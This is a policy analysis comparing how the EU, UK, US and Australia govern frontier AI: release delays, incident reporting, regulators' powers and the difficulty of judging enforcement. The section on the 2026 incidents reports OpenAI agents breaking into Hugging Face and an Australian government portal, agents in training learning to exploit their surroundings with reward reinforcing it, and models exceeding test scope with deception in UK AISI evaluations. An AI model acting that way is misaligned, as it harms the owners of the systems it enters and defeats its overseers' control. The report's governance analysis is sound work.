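A safety law could also make developers hold models back. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

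The study found 68 cases. It seems to count a model twice if it came late to both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 are roughly 41 and 26, which add up to about 68. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 (82%) mainly to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

The regulation that delayed releases was mostly data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, as *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) also reported. The Act's rules for models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

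Britain's data protection law is similar to the EU's, so GovAI attributes the gap between 7% and 11% to stricter enforcement and slower guidance in the EU. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of the burden an AI safety law would impose than it first appears.

The reasons for delays are less certain than the dates. A company that is not ready to launch may blame a regulator, and researchers relying on public sources cannot always tell when this happens. The percentages also count minor models and flagships equally. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could use the model through its API immediately. Delays became rarer over time, and none affected a public release in the first five months of 2026. GovAI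 suggests that American national security policy may now restrict European access more than regulation does.

Whether a delay improves safety depends on where else the model is available. If a developer withholds a model only from the EU, a criminal elsewhere can still use it to attack a European hospital, while the hospital's security staff must wait for it. A regional delay is better at preventing harm to the model's users, such as misuse of their personal data.

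A worldwide delay also keeps the model from most attackers and gives testers more time. OpenAI continued testing GPT-5.6 during its 13-day preview. The developer bears most of the financial cost. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 20 weeks, a two-week delay uses up a tenth of it. The benefit is harder to calculate because it depends on what the testers find and whether the developer fixes it.

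### Who learned of the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government website and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Public authorities learned of the two intrusions in very different ways.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of intrusion | July 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
| First public body known to have learned of it | Law enforcement, by 16 July | Australian government, in mid-September |
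| Who told it | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| What it could demand | Evidence, under general criminal law | Nothing under any AI-specific law |

Hugging Face, a technology company, quickly detected the intrusion itself but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. The Australian government, by contrast, depended on OpenAI to tell it about an intrusion into the government's own website.

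After OpenAI's announcement, the White House was monitoring the Hugging Face incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. This required no legal power. One of the earliest known legal demands was a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, who has no special responsibility for AI. He sent it to OpenAI in the week of 24 August, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, and other states' attorneys general also approached the company. The AI Office's known request to OpenAI about the incidents came in October.

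None of these authorities had seen the earlier warning signs inside OpenAI. The company's investigation found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their normal tools failed. OpenAI's training system sometimes rewarded them for it, which may have reinforced the behaviour. A test shortly before release could easily miss this history. A reporting law would reveal it only if the law covered near misses during training and the developer had recognised the problem.

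UK AISI also supplied information about incidents, but these came from its own tests. OpenAI says the institute contacted it on 3 August about an evaluation that had begun nine days earlier. Models had gone beyond the permitted scope 19 times. Two cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another developer's models. A model's attack on the real software project in July showed the risks of such testing. UK AISI said it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

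### A disputed test in four systems

In this invented case, an American developer plans to release a model worldwide in four weeks. Testers switch off its safeguards and find that it can break into a well-defended hospital network in six out of ten attempts. The developer objects that the test network was unrealistic and that the public version will refuse such requests. The testers expect someone to find a jailbreak soon after launch.

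If a developer has shared its model with UK AISI, the institute can explain its findings, recommend fixes and warn ministers. It has no authority to make the developer follow its advice. It could publish a warning, but it would risk losing access to the next model.

Suppose the EU's Scientific Panel sends the AI Office an alert about the disputed finding. The office takes the full two weeks to decide whether to act, then spends 20 business days on an evaluation. Even if the developer grants access immediately and consulting the AI Board takes no time, the process takes six weeks, but the model launches after four.

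The EU has little practical power to stop a launch, because the Act does not make a developer wait for an evaluation. The Commission could try to restrict the model earlier, but it would have little evidence, and the developer could argue that the rules do not yet cover a model that is not on the market. After the launch, the Commission has the strongest powers of the four systems and can order a withdrawal if the evaluation confirms the danger, but somebody may already have used the model to attack a hospital by then.

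In the United States, CAISI, like UK AISI, cannot overrule a developer that disagrees with it. The developer can also decline the NSA's voluntary review. But the government could ask for a limited release, as it did with GPT-5.6, or the Department of Commerce could send an export-control letter the same day. The letter would not cover American users, so a company that can verify nationality could still launch on time in the United States, and an American criminal could then use the model to attack the hospital.

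Under Australia's planned law, the regulator could seek a penalty if the developer launched without reducing a major risk, but it could not stop the launch. To win the penalty, it would have to show that the disputed danger counts as a major risk.

The case depends on a technical disagreement that someone has to settle before the launch. An EU evaluation with independent experts could settle it, but probably not within four weeks. No law in Britain or the United States provides for such a decision.

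### Why nobody can rank the designs yet

The AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months. Suppose serious incidents occur at random, four times a year on average, and the new powers make no difference. The chance of seeing none in four months is still

$$e^{-4/3} \approx 0.26$$

A quiet autumn would therefore have been weak evidence that enforcement works. A full year would not help much. With the same average and no effect from the law, the chance of two incidents or fewer in a year is

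$$e^{-4}\left(1 + 4 + \frac{4^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.24$$

Even a law that halved the number of incidents could easily look like luck.

Developers sell much the same models everywhere, so comparing countries does not show which design has done more for safety. When OpenAI repairs a safeguard after a British test, French and American users benefit too. If the EU's Code leads a company to test more carefully, people in Britain benefit as well. A country with a weak safety body may therefore appear just as safe as one with a strong regulator.

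The effects of individual events in 2026 are also hard to separate. Between June and October, the US government restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, the EU began enforcing its rules, a state attorney general issued a subpoena, and UK AISI nearly lost access to new models. If OpenAI improved its safeguards that autumn, any of these events or complaints from customers could have been the reason.

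The published evidence also favours technical centres because companies have described repairs that followed government tests, while most of what passes between a developer and the AI Office is confidential. The office would look idle even if it had privately persuaded a company to fix ten flaws, and UK AISI's record might look just as good as it does now if developers had ignored its most worrying findings.

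Even the successes of voluntary testing do not show what would happen without regulators. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of working with UK AISI and CAISI in September 2025, both companies had already signed the EU's Code of Practice and knew that the Commission would soon be able to fine them. Outsiders cannot tell how much that prospect influenced the repairs they made for the two testing bodies, which had no power to fine them.
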